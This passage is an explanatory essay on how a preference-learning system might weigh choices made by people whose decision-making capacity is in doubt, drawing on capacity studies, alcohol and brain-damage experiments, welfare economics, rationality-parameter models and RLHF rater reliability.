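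Sessums and colleagues estimate that clinicians recognised only 42% of patients who lacked capacity, although they were nearly eight times as likely to judge a patient incapable if the patient lacked capacity than if the patient had it. About 26 of every 100 people on a medical ward lack capacity. At these rates, doctors would recognise 11 of them, miss 15, and wrongly judge about 4 of the other 74 incapable. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a clinical review for family doctors, says that nobody knows whether doctors fail to see the problem or are reluctant to record it.

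*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* reports that 52 of 195 people newly admitted to a university hospital lacked capacity. Thirty-eight of them were unconscious, severely confused or otherwise obviously unable to decide, and a psychiatrist identified the other 14.

The Mini-Mental State Examination, a common 30-point test of memory, attention and orientation, helps identify incapacity only when the score is high or low. If we start from the 26% rate on medical wards and apply the figures from Sessums and colleagues, a score below 20 raises the probability of incapacity to about 69%, and a score above 24 lowers it to about 5%. A score from 20 to 24 barely changes it, to 23%.

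### The MacArthur study

The most detailed comparison between diagnoses is still Grisso and Appelbaum's *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (1995). They tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with angina (chest pain caused by heart disease). They also tested 249 healthy people from the same communities, each matched to a patient by age, sex, race, education and occupation.

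The tests covered three abilities, which correspond to standards that American courts use.

- For *understanding*, researchers described an illness and its treatments, and participants explained the information in their own words.
- For *reasoning*, participants recommended a treatment to an imaginary patient, gave their reasons, and solved short problems about comparisons and probabilities.
- For *appreciation*, patients said whether they accepted that they had the symptoms in their medical records, and that treatment might help.

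Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5% of any healthy group would fall below them.

| | Schizophrenia | Depression | Angina | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired understanding | 28.0% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Impaired reasoning | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Impaired appreciation | 22.6% | 11.9% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Adequate on every test taken | 48.1% | 76.1% | 87.8% | 96.0% |

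About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any given test, but fewer than half passed all three. Different patients failed different tests, so the share who seem impaired depends heavily on which abilities a court requires.

How staff explained the treatment also made a difference. Participants first heard all the information at once, then again one paragraph at a time. The average understanding score of the patients with schizophrenia rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10, slightly above the 6.1 the healthy group scored the first time. Some of the gain must have come from hearing the information twice, and the healthy group improved even more. But the result is still good support for the English rule that assessors must try to help people decide before finding that they can't.

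Patients' reasons for doubting treatment are useful for inferring their preferences. Among patients who denied that treatment could help, most of those with schizophrenia believed that someone meant it to harm them, while most of those with depression believed that they were too ill for anything to work. A depressed woman who refuses a drug for that reason may still want very much to get better. Her refusal is evidence that she believes the drug won't work, but an observer who does not ask why she refused will probably misread it as a sign of what she wants.

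The part of the reasoning test most relevant to a preference learner measured how consistently people applied their own preferences when choosing between options. In the schizophrenia group, 49% scored in the lowest band, compared with 36% of their healthy counterparts. The gap was much wider on the probability problems, at 43% against 11%. Serious illness therefore seems to impair people's calculations more than their ability to apply their own preferences, although a few test questions are weak evidence for such a general claim.

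Impairment is probably more common than the study found. Doctors asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed patients, and others refused or went home first. The study also had no group of patients with mania, so it provides little evidence about the woman who bought the motorcycle.

### What would a rule based on diagnosis get wrong?

Suppose a rule treated everyone in hospital with schizophrenia as incapable and everyone else as capable. If we count people as capable only when they performed adequately on every test, the rule would be wrong about 78 of the 498 people. It would wrongly classify 36 of the 75 patients with schizophrenia as incapable, and 22 people with depression, 10 with angina and 10 healthy people as capable.

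| Rule | Wrongly treated as incapable | Wrongly treated as capable | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is capable | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| People with schizophrenia are incapable | 36 | 42 | 78 |
| People with schizophrenia or depression are incapable | 106 | 20 | 126 |

So a rule based on a schizophrenia diagnosis is barely better than one that ignores diagnosis, and adding depression makes the rule much worse. The totals depend on how many people of each kind the researchers recruited, so a hospital with a different mix of patients would get different totals. Grisso and Appelbaum also warn that a low score is not a legal finding of incapacity, and they expected judges to find many low scorers competent.

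A diagnosis is still informative. The patients with schizophrenia were about 13 times as likely as the healthy participants to fail at least one test.

The severity of a patient's symptoms is not always a better guide to understanding and reasoning than the diagnosis. In the schizophrenia group, patients with more disorganised thinking understood less, but among the depressed patients, severity was unrelated to understanding or reasoning. *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* reports the same for 26 female outpatients being treated for major depression. Almost all of them did well, however depressed they were.

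Whether a patient agrees with the doctor is an even worse guide. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a study in which about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment, far below the rate of impairment they found in schizophrenia. Most impaired patients must therefore have accepted treatment. Boyle says doctors tend to assess capacity only when a patient refuses, so they will miss these patients.

### Does brain damage make choices inconsistent?

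Capacity tests examine how someone thinks about a decision, while GARP, the consistency condition that economists used with children, examines only the choices. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011), applied it to people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Activity there rises and falls with how much a person wants something. People with this damage made inconsistent choices more often than both healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe.

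This is the clearest case of an impairment that makes choices less consistent, but the inconsistency has two possible explanations. Suppose a patient picks chocolate bar A over B, B over C, and then C over A. She may have no ranking at all, in which case she would pick C over A every time. Or she may have a ranking that fluctuates, so that she usually prefers A to C but chose C today. A preference learner can recover a fluctuating ranking from enough repeated choices, but if she has no ranking, there is nothing for it to find.

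In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) separated these explanations by having each person choose between the same pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles 15 times. They tested 13 people with ventromedial frontal damage, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people.

Their test assumes that a person has some consistent ranking in mind at every choice, but that the ranking can change from one choice to the next. Whenever she ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C. She can therefore prefer C to A only at moments when she has reversed at least one of the other two pairs, which gives

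P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

Suppose a person picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If her choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings, she must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If she picks A over C only 30% of the time, no such mixture can explain her choices.

None of the patients with ventromedial damage failed in any category. Healthy people failed five of their 60 tests, four of them involving gambles. The patients still contradicted their own overall rankings in about 10% of the choices they made only once, compared with 6% for healthy people. When Yu and colleagues fitted a model to the patients' choices and reaction times, the only difference they found was more random variation. People with other frontal damage also contradicted their rankings in about 9% of choices, so the problem may not be specific to ventromedial damage.

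Yu and colleagues conclude that such patients have real but unstable preferences. The evidence favours that conclusion, though even someone who tossed a coin for every choice would easily pass their test, since picking each option 50% of the time satisfies the formula. One patient came fairly close to choosing artworks at random, picking the higher-ranked one only 53% to 73% of the time. Another patient always chose either of their two favourite chocolate bars over either of their two least favourite, which is hard to explain without a preference.

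Damage to the same region can also produce choices that are consistent but wrong. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, patients learned which actions earned them which foods, then ate one food until they no longer wanted it. Their ratings of that food fell normally, but they kept choosing the action that produced it out of habit. Asking them how much they liked the food would reveal the change, whereas repeating the choice would give the same misleading answer each time.

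### Do drunk people contradict themselves?

Daniel Burghart, Paul Glimcher and Stephanie Lazzaro (2013) measured the blood alcohol of customers at a bar and gave them the GARP test, using choices with real budgets. People well above the legal limit for driving (0.08% in most of America) satisfied GARP about as often as sober customers did. A second experiment tested the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery not reverse your preference between them. Drinkers also did about as well as sober people on this test.

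A third experiment found that women who had drunk more were more willing to take risks, while men took about the same risks however much they had drunk. At low alcohol levels, women avoided risk more than men. The researchers estimated that the two sexes would have the same attitude to risk at nearly twice the driving limit.

These customers chose how much to drink, so women who were already bolder may have drunk more. In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid this problem by deciding who gets alcohol, but the results for women conflict. Corazzini and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, asked people the price at which they would sell various lottery tickets. Alcohol had no effect on men's willingness to take risks, and there was some sign that it made women more cautious. It did make people more impatient, which matters more for the rickshaw drivers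 discussed below.

Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, gave 41 people enough vodka and tonic to reach a blood alcohol level of about 0.08%, and another 41 plain tonic in cups that smelled of vodka. Both groups then answered 59 questions. Alcohol had no significant effect on logic problems, choices about risk, overconfidence or choices between snacks. Drinkers cooperated more and gave more money away, whereas drinkers in Corazzini's study had given less to charity. Surprisingly, they were also better at guessing quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. With only 41 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

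Denis McCarthy and Clintin Davis-Stober's group has tested whether drunk people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The same people chose between lotteries both sober and after an intoxicating dose of alcohol, and the researchers distinguished stable preferences with occasional errors from preferences that varied. Alcohol made little difference to whether people's preferences were transitive, but for a minority it changed how they perceived or chose between very similar lotteries, and so changed some of their preferences.

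*Acute alcohol effects on risky sexual decision making* (Hatz, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, 2020), from the same group, reports a similar pattern in decisions about sex. Nearly all participants traded one consideration off against another, whether or not they had drunk alcohol. A drunk person might still weigh the risk against the attraction, but give less weight to the risk and more to the attraction.

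These results can't be assumed to apply to the man who had been drinking since noon. Researchers can't ethically make volunteers as drunk as a person must be to get out of a contract, and someone who can't follow the instructions can't take the test. Laboratory studies can also miss the effect of setting. Long (2023), in *Environment, alcohol intoxication and overconfidence*, found that being drunk in a bar changed people's behaviour in a way that being drunk alone did not, and that people underestimated how much they had changed. But for ordinary drunkenness, the findings agree fairly well and give little support to the idea that drink makes choices random.

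### Drivers who paid to stay sober

None of these experiments tested whether the choices people made when drunk were the ones they wanted when sober. The economist Frank Schilbach came closer to testing this in a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. Schilbach (2014) is the first version of the paper, and he published the final version in 2019.

The drivers were poor, and many drank during the working day. They visited a study office daily, took a breath test and received a payment. One group got a flat 90 rupees. A second got 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. A third could choose between this sobriety incentive and a flat payment, and Schilbach varied the flat payment to see how much money they would give up for the incentive.

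| Flat payment on offer | What a driver gives up by choosing the incentive |
|---|---|
| 90 rupees | 30 rupees on days he arrives drunk; he gains 30 on sober days |
| 120 rupees | 60 rupees on days he arrives drunk; nothing on sober days |
| 150 rupees | 90 rupees on days he arrives drunk; 30 on sober days |

Choosing the incentive over 90 rupees proves little, because a driver who expects to be sober makes money from it. But a driver who chooses it over 120 or 150 rupees can never come out ahead. More than half the drivers still chose it over 120 rupees, and about a third over 150. Those who turned down 150 gave up roughly a tenth of a day's income even if they never drank before a visit. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to drink less during the day and did not trust themselves to do it without help. Some may also have wanted to please the researchers, although this was an expensive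 way to do so.

Drivers randomly assigned to receive the incentives drank less during the day, but their overall drinking did not fall, so they were mostly drinking later. They worked and earned about as much as before. But they saved about 50% more in an account at the study office, and the money they no longer spent on alcohol did not fully account for the increase.

Schilbach also gave some drivers a savings account they could not withdraw from until the study ended. Locking the money away made less difference to drivers who had the sobriety incentive. This suggests that drivers who were sober more often needed the lock less, presumably because they were better at leaving the money alone. The result fits Corazzini's finding that alcohol makes people impatient.

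### What can a consistency test detect?

Suppose a driver named Kumar can have 100 rupees tonight, 130 tomorrow or 160 next week. He prefers to wait for the largest sum when he is sober, but wants the money as soon as possible when he is drunk.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 160 next week | 130 tomorrow | 100 tonight |
| Drunk | 100 tonight | 130 tomorrow | 160 next week |

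An economist who tested Kumar only when he was drunk would find his choices perfectly consistent. He takes tonight's money over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over next week's, and tonight's over next week's. His sober choices are also perfectly consistent, but they are the opposite of his drunken ones. The same could have been true of the customers in the bar without changing their GARP scores.

Contradictions appear when somebody combines a person's drunk and sober choices. Suppose that a man, when drunk, chooses money tonight over money tomorrow, and money tomorrow over money next week. When sober, he chooses money next week over money tonight. An observer who didn't know when he had been drinking would see circular preferences, much like those of the brain-damaged patients, and might conclude that he was careless about money.

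The more sophisticated test that Yu and colleagues used would not reveal the difference either. If Kumar is sober for three-quarters of his choices, and his drinking is unrelated to which sums he is offered, he will take the later sum 75% of the time in every pair. That satisfies the formula, because he has a consistent ranking at every moment. From the percentages alone, he seems to have a mild preference for waiting, although he strongly prefers to wait when sober and strongly prefers not to when drunk.

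With a record of his breath tests, an observer could sort the choices by alcohol level. This would reveal two consistent rankings and exactly how they differed. The three kinds of unreliability in these experiments therefore require different evidence.

| Kind of unreliability | Example | Does a consistency test detect it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable preferences | Patients with frontal damage choosing between chocolate bars | Often, if they make enough choices | Repeating the same choice |
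| A habit that no longer matches what the person likes | Patients who keep choosing a food they are tired of | No | Asking how much they like it |
| Preferences that shift with a temporary state | Kumar | Only if the test mixes choices from both states | Recording the state at each choice |

But even a complete record of Kumar's drinking can't show which ranking he really holds, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Schilbach's drivers gave a different kind of evidence when they paid for an incentive to stay sober, which showed that they wanted to be sober. If Kumar turned down a flat 150 rupees in favor of the incentive, that would be a strong reason to think he would rather be guided by his sober choices, at least during the working day. It would be weaker evidence about his savings, since he might want to be sober to drive safely or to avoid a quarrel at home.

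The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude about the drivers who preferred the flat payment. Some may have wanted to stay sober but doubted that the incentive would work, and so expected to lose money by choosing it. Others may have been content to drink in the afternoon and save less. A system that overrode their drunken choices because most of their colleagues had paid to stay sober would be judging them by their group, much as a status test does.

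## How should a preference learner weigh a choice from someone who may lack capacity?

Nina, the woman in the earlier example, bought a motorcycle during a manic episode. A preference learner has a record of the purchase and some reason to doubt that she had capacity. It can drop the purchase from its data. It can keep the purchase but lower β, the rationality parameter, so that the purchase is weaker evidence of what she wants. Or it can model the direction in which mania pushes people, so that buying a motorcycle counts for less and turning one down counts for more.

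### Dropping the choice

Economists have a theory of when to drop a choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, asked how to tell whether a policy makes people better off when their own choices conflict. (The final version appeared in 2009.)

In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but should not matter to an outside planner, such as which option comes first on a list. The planner selects the situations that count as guidance, called the welfare-relevant domain. Option x beats option y if, within that domain, the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation contains no cycles, however erratic the choices are. They also prove that no other rule can make finer distinctions without overruling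 some choice inside the domain.

Mania may not be an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person experiences, so a planner should take it into account. They suggest testing whether the condition would change if somebody else made the decision. If Nina's sister decided for her, the chooser would no longer be manic, but Nina would still be manic while she rode the motorcycle and might enjoy it more as a result.

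Suppose we treat it as ancillary anyway. Nina turned the motorcycle down in March, when she was well, and bought it in June. If both situations are in the domain, the framework ranks neither option above the other. If the planner deletes June, keeping the money ranks above buying, and deleting March instead reverses the ranking. The planner can settle the conflict by deleting a situation, but can't determine which one to delete from the choices alone.

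Bernheim and Rangel therefore look for outside evidence that the person misperceived the options because of a lapse of attention or memory, a bad forecast, or a failure to learn from experience. In one example, someone picks x after hearing the options described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows damage to the person's visual system, the choice of x is the better guide. They also accept simpler evidence, such as a short test showing that the person had missed an important fact. An assessor looks for much the same evidence when applying the "understand" part of the English capacity test.

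Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and it contradicts their choices in sound situations. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who know that traffic comes from the right but step into the road after looking left. This definition treats a mistake as a misunderstanding of the options. It fits a buyer who thinks her 4,000 dollars is a refundable deposit much better than it fits Nina, who knows the price and buys anyway. They mention impairments that stop people from doing what they want, but only in a footnote.

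People might be able to settle the matter themselves by choosing which of their choices should count. Schilbach's rickshaw drivers seemed to do this when they paid for an incentive to stay sober. Bernheim and Rangel are sceptical, because a choice between choices is just another choice situation. When Kumar, the driver who wants his money sooner when he is drunk, takes the incentive while sober, he shows only that he favours his sober choices when he is sober. A planner who treats that choice as decisive still has to explain why the drunken choices don't count. This is a good reason not to treat taking the incentive as proof, but a learner that deals in probabilities can still use it as evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if Kumar also took the incentive when he was drunk.

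Following the choice a person makes most often also has problems. There is no natural way to count situations, and the best guide to what the person wants may be a rare one, such as the one morning a week when a patient is lucid.

For a preference learner, dropping a choice is the same as setting β to zero. The learner loses little information if the person has made many sound choices of the same kind. But Bernheim and Rangel accept that all or most of the choices of young children and people with dementia may be suspect. They suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound instead. For Margaret, the woman with moderate dementia, the learner would then rely on other people's taste in soup even though she can point to the one she wants.

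### Keeping the choice with a lower β

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either Nina prefers buying the motorcycle (A) by one unit, or she prefers keeping her money (B) by one unit. She chooses A. Under the noisy-choice model, she does this with probability 1/(1 + e^−β) if she prefers A, and 1/(1 + e^β) if she prefers B. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that she prefers A:

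odds = e^β to 1

With β = 2, Nina would pick her preferred option 88% of the time, and the odds for A would be 7.4 to 1. With β = 0.2, she would pick it only 55% of the time, and the odds would be 1.2 to 1. These values of β are only illustrations, since none of the experiments on capacity measured β for mania.

The learner usually won't know which β applies. Suppose it knows only that Nina belongs to a group labelled "lacks capacity", and that the label is wrong for half the group. This is a realistic error rate, since about half the inpatients with schizophrenia in the MacArthur study did adequately on every test. The learner should then average the two probabilities. Nina picks the option she prefers with probability (0.88 + 0.55)/2, or about 0.715, and the other one with probability 0.285, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1. (Averaging the two values of β instead would give 3 to 1, which is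 too confident.)

Now suppose someone does a functional assessment, asking Nina what she is buying and why, and concludes that she is 90% likely to be choosing without impairment. The same calculation with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 5.6 to 1.

| What the learner assumes about the purchase | Odds that Nina prefers the motorcycle | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals nothing (dropped) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
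| She was impaired (β = 0.2) | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| She was as likely to be unimpaired as impaired | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| She was 90% likely to be unimpaired | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| She was unimpaired (β = 2) | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Allowing for the fact that the label is often wrong raises the odds from 1.2 to 2.5, without any new information about Nina. The assessment then more than doubles them again, but only if the assessor is good, and untrained assessors may be close to guessing in borderline cases.

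When β is low, a learner can make up for poor choices by collecting more of them, but only if the errors in those choices are independent. If they are, ten choices of A at β = 0.2 multiply to e^(0.2 × 10), which is 7.4 to 1, the same as one choice at β = 2. If Nina bought ten things in one manic weekend, the errors are not independent, because the same mood affected all ten purchases.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n observations have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

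n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, Nina's ten purchases are worth about five, and the odds fall from 7.4 to roughly 3 to 1. If the correlation is 1, they are worth one purchase, and the odds are back to 1.2 to 1. The loss is far greater in large groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider 1,000 people who rate answers for training a language model and work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With the same correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters count as about 48.

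Repeated choices cause more trouble if the learner also uses them to estimate β. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to Nina having a β of 2 or 0.2, and she then chooses A ten times. Someone with a β of 0.2 would rarely make the same choice ten times in a row, so the learner treats her as reliable, and the odds that she prefers A rise to about 830 to 1. But a steady push towards spending would also produce ten purchases in a row.

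### Modelling the direction of the error

To represent such a push, we can add a tilt, t, inside the exponent:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β(u_A − u_B) + t)))

A positive t makes Nina more likely to buy, regardless of what she wants. If β is 2, as for an unimpaired person, and t is also 2, the tilt exactly cancels a one-unit preference for keeping the money.

| | Nina buys | Nina declines |
|---|---|---|
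| Probability if she prefers the motorcycle | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Probability if she prefers the money | 50% | 50% |
| What the learner should conclude | 2 to 1 that she prefers the motorcycle | 28 to 1 that she prefers the money |

Without the tilt, either choice would give odds of 7.4 to 1 for the option she picked. With the tilt, buying the motorcycle is weak evidence because she might well have bought it even if she didn't prefer it, while declining is very strong evidence because she chose against the tilt.

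No single β can reproduce both results. It would have to be about 0.7 to get 2 to 1 from a purchase, and about 3.3 to get 28 to 1 from a refusal. Lowering β weakens the evidence from both choices, but the evidence from a refusal should become stronger. A tilt of any size weakens the evidence from the choice it favours and strengthens the evidence from the other by the same factor, so the two odds always multiply to e^(2β), which is about 55 here.

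The difference matters more over several choices. Suppose Nina gets ten such offers while she is manic, buys seven times and declines three.

| Model | Conclusion from seven purchases and three refusals |
|---|---|
| β = 2, no tilt | About 3,000 to 1 that she prefers buying |
| β = 0.2, no tilt | 2.2 to 1 that she prefers buying |
| β = 2, tilt of 2 towards buying | About 190 to 1 that she prefers keeping her money |

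If her choices really are biased toward buying, lowering β (how reliably the learner assumes she chooses what she prefers) makes the learner less confident, but it still wrongly infers that she prefers to buy. With a bias that strong, someone who preferred buying would almost never decline three times out of ten, so her refusals suggest that she prefers not to buy.

If the tilt doesn't exist, modelling it is much worse than lowering β. Suppose Nina was never manic and has a β of 2. Her ten choices are then strong evidence that she likes buying, but a learner that models the tilt treats them as strong evidence that she doesn't. So modelling a tilt makes sense only when there is good reason to think that an impairment pushes people in a known direction. There probably is for mania and spending, but not for alcohol and risk, because experiments have had conflicting results on whether alcohol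 makes women bolder or more cautious. Lowering β is safer in that case.

The size of the tilt is also hard to learn. A woman who prefers buying by one unit and has no tilt chooses exactly like a woman who prefers keeping her money by one unit and has a tilt of 4, because the exponent has the same value in both cases. We could not tell the two women apart even from years of manic choices. We could learn Nina's tilt by comparing her manic choices with those she makes when well, but only if we assume that mania changes how she decides but not what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that a normative assumption, and we cannot test it using her choices.

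Averaging also won't remove a bias that many people share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that long exposure to distressing material may change which answers paid raters prefer. If a fifth of all ratings came from raters affected this way, and the effect made them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer, the overall share of such answers would rise by 3 points however many raters there were. The size of any such shift in real training data is unknown.

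### Can a system learn β or the bias from data?

Researchers have been trying to estimate these quantities for about a decade. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models giving in to temptation, an error with a clear direction. Its simulated people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient they are. If k is 1 and d is in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55 today, so they take 100 dollars now. But they would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 in 30, so they plan to wait and then abandon the plan when the smaller reward is close.

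In one example, a simulated person goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. The program compares many combinations of preferences, impatience and random noise, and calculates a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A model without temptation would infer a preference for donuts and treat the cafe visit as noise. Similarly, with a tilt of 2, Nina's two purchases and one refusal give odds of about 7 to 1 that she would rather keep her money.

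The program reached this conclusion because the researchers had built in an assumption about how tempted people behave. They also showed 120 volunteers maps of similar journeys, including earlier visits to the cafe, and asked them to rate possible explanations. The volunteers rated temptation highest. This is good evidence that people share the program's assumption, but it can't show that the assumption is right, because the diners on the maps had no real preferences to check it against.

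In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known goal in a simple grid game, so that any departure from the goal was an error, and found the β that best explained the errors. They then used that β to infer goals the system did not know. In a test with seven volunteers, this calibration worked better than assuming β = 1 when the controls were slippery, and no worse when the task was easy.

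Their simulations also showed that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. Nina's example shows why. If her true β is 0.2 and the learner assumes 2, it will be 88% sure of conclusions that are right 55% of the time. If the values are reversed, it will be 55% sure of conclusions that are right 88% of the time. This is a decent argument for choosing a low β when someone's capacity is in doubt and nothing else is known.

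A fitted β helped with some systematic errors too, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism. It would probably not help much with mania, because calibration measures how well people pursue a goal someone else has given them. Nina might quickly find the best route through a grid and still spend too much of her own money.

Using the wrong kind of model of a person's irrationality can do more harm to inference than the irrationality itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inferring a simulated person's preferences using the correct model of their irrationality with inferring them by always assuming random noise. The loss from assuming noise was much larger than the differences between irrationalities. Some irrationalities made preferences easier to infer, as with Nina, whose refusal is more informative when she is manic than when she is well.

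Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case a preference learner needs a nearly perfect model of a person's behaviour. For any set of observed actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose real goals are very different from the ones it infers. But the construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data.

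Hong and colleagues then added a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to pick vanilla. Under that condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the model of it, so a better model lowers the limit on the error. They tested this on a Moon-landing game with data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the model got closer to how these people really played, the inferred goals became more accurate.

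The tilt behaves in the same way. If the true tilt is 2 and the learner assumes 1.5, it treats a purchase as 2.6 to 1 evidence instead of 2 to 1, and a refusal as 21 to 1 instead of 28 to 1. Neither error is serious, but getting the tilt's direction wrong is, because the learner would then treat a purchase as 28 to 1 evidence and a refusal as only 2 to 1. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify a single true reward, so their guarantee doesn't cover the problem of distinguishing a tilt from a preference.

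### Which raters are reliable, and when?

Most recent work concerns people who compare answers from language models. Developers typically use the same rationality parameter β for every rater and every comparison, as Horter, Markham and colleagues note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), but some newer methods let it vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) treats a rater's rationality as a function of context and estimates that function together with the reward. Context could in principle include the hour, the length of the shift or the result of a breath test. Because the model multiplies rationality by the difference in reward between two answers, reversing the sign of both would leave every prediction the same, so researchers have to assume that raters mostly prefer the better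 answer.

*PEBS* (2026) calibrates each rater separately but pulls the estimates towards the group average, which is called shrinkage. In such methods, the pull is usually strongest for people with little data. A learner could assess capacity in the same way, starting from what is typical of people with Nina's diagnosis and relying on that less as it gathered evidence about her.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true preference. Such a table can represent a tilt toward one answer. Nina's would show that she buys 98% of the time when she prefers to buy and 50% of the time when she doesn't. But the method infers the true preference from several raters' judgments of the same pair of answers. Nobody else can report whether Nina wants a motorcycle, and if all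 the raters share a tilt, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

Another way to measure reliability is to ask the same person the same question more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters also scored material about 13 points less harmful on average, so they differed from the other raters in more than random noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

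This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will be consistent automatically, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters improves the trained model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not have picked out the inconsistent raters by the groups they belonged to.

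Horter and colleagues themselves set β separately for every choice. They asked a language model to estimate the probability D that a choice reflected a known bias, such as clinging to a first impression, and calculated

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. They tested the method on a large set of questions with known best answers, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

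| Treatment of the simulated ratings | How often the trained model gave the best answer |
|---|---|
| No training on them | 42.4% |
| The same β for every rating | About 1.7% |
| β set separately for each rating | 67.6% |

Whether the fixed β was 0.1 or 1 made no real difference. Discounting every rating equally still lets the biased majority determine the result, just as the learner with a low β still reached the wrong conclusion about Nina's ten offers.

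Horter and colleagues attach D to the answer the rater chose rather than to the question. If they discounted every answer to a tricky question, they would also discount the answers of people who had seen through the trick. Their method captures part of the effect of a tilt, but β in their formula can never exceed 1. A choice against the bias therefore gets at most its ordinary weight, while under the tilt model it should get more.

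The method is also an outcome test, because the judge decides whether a choice is unreliable by looking at what the person chose. That is reasonable for questions with a right answer, but whether to buy a motorcycle has no right answer, and a judge who thinks motorcycles are foolish will find bias in every purchase. Even on questions with right answers, the results depended heavily on how well the judge could detect bias. Where it could spot a type of bias more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, and where it was nearly guessing, accuracy hardly changed. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they correct only errors psychologists have long documented.

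### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. The 2025 review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write an advance directive, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. In many countries, a relative then has to make a "substituted judgment" by choosing what they think the patient would have chosen. Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

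In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the plan to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and wishes in imaginary medical situations, then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's suggestion for people whose own choices are all suspect, and it has the same weakness. The prediction rests on facts like age and religion, and the patient may have disagreed with most people who share them. Critics described this as a threat to autonomy.

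Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed using the patient's own records instead. Their personalised predictor, or P4, would be a language model further trained on the patient's writing, such as social media posts. Bioethicists still disagree about it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 reply, proposes a different AI system, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, also from 2026, defends the general idea.

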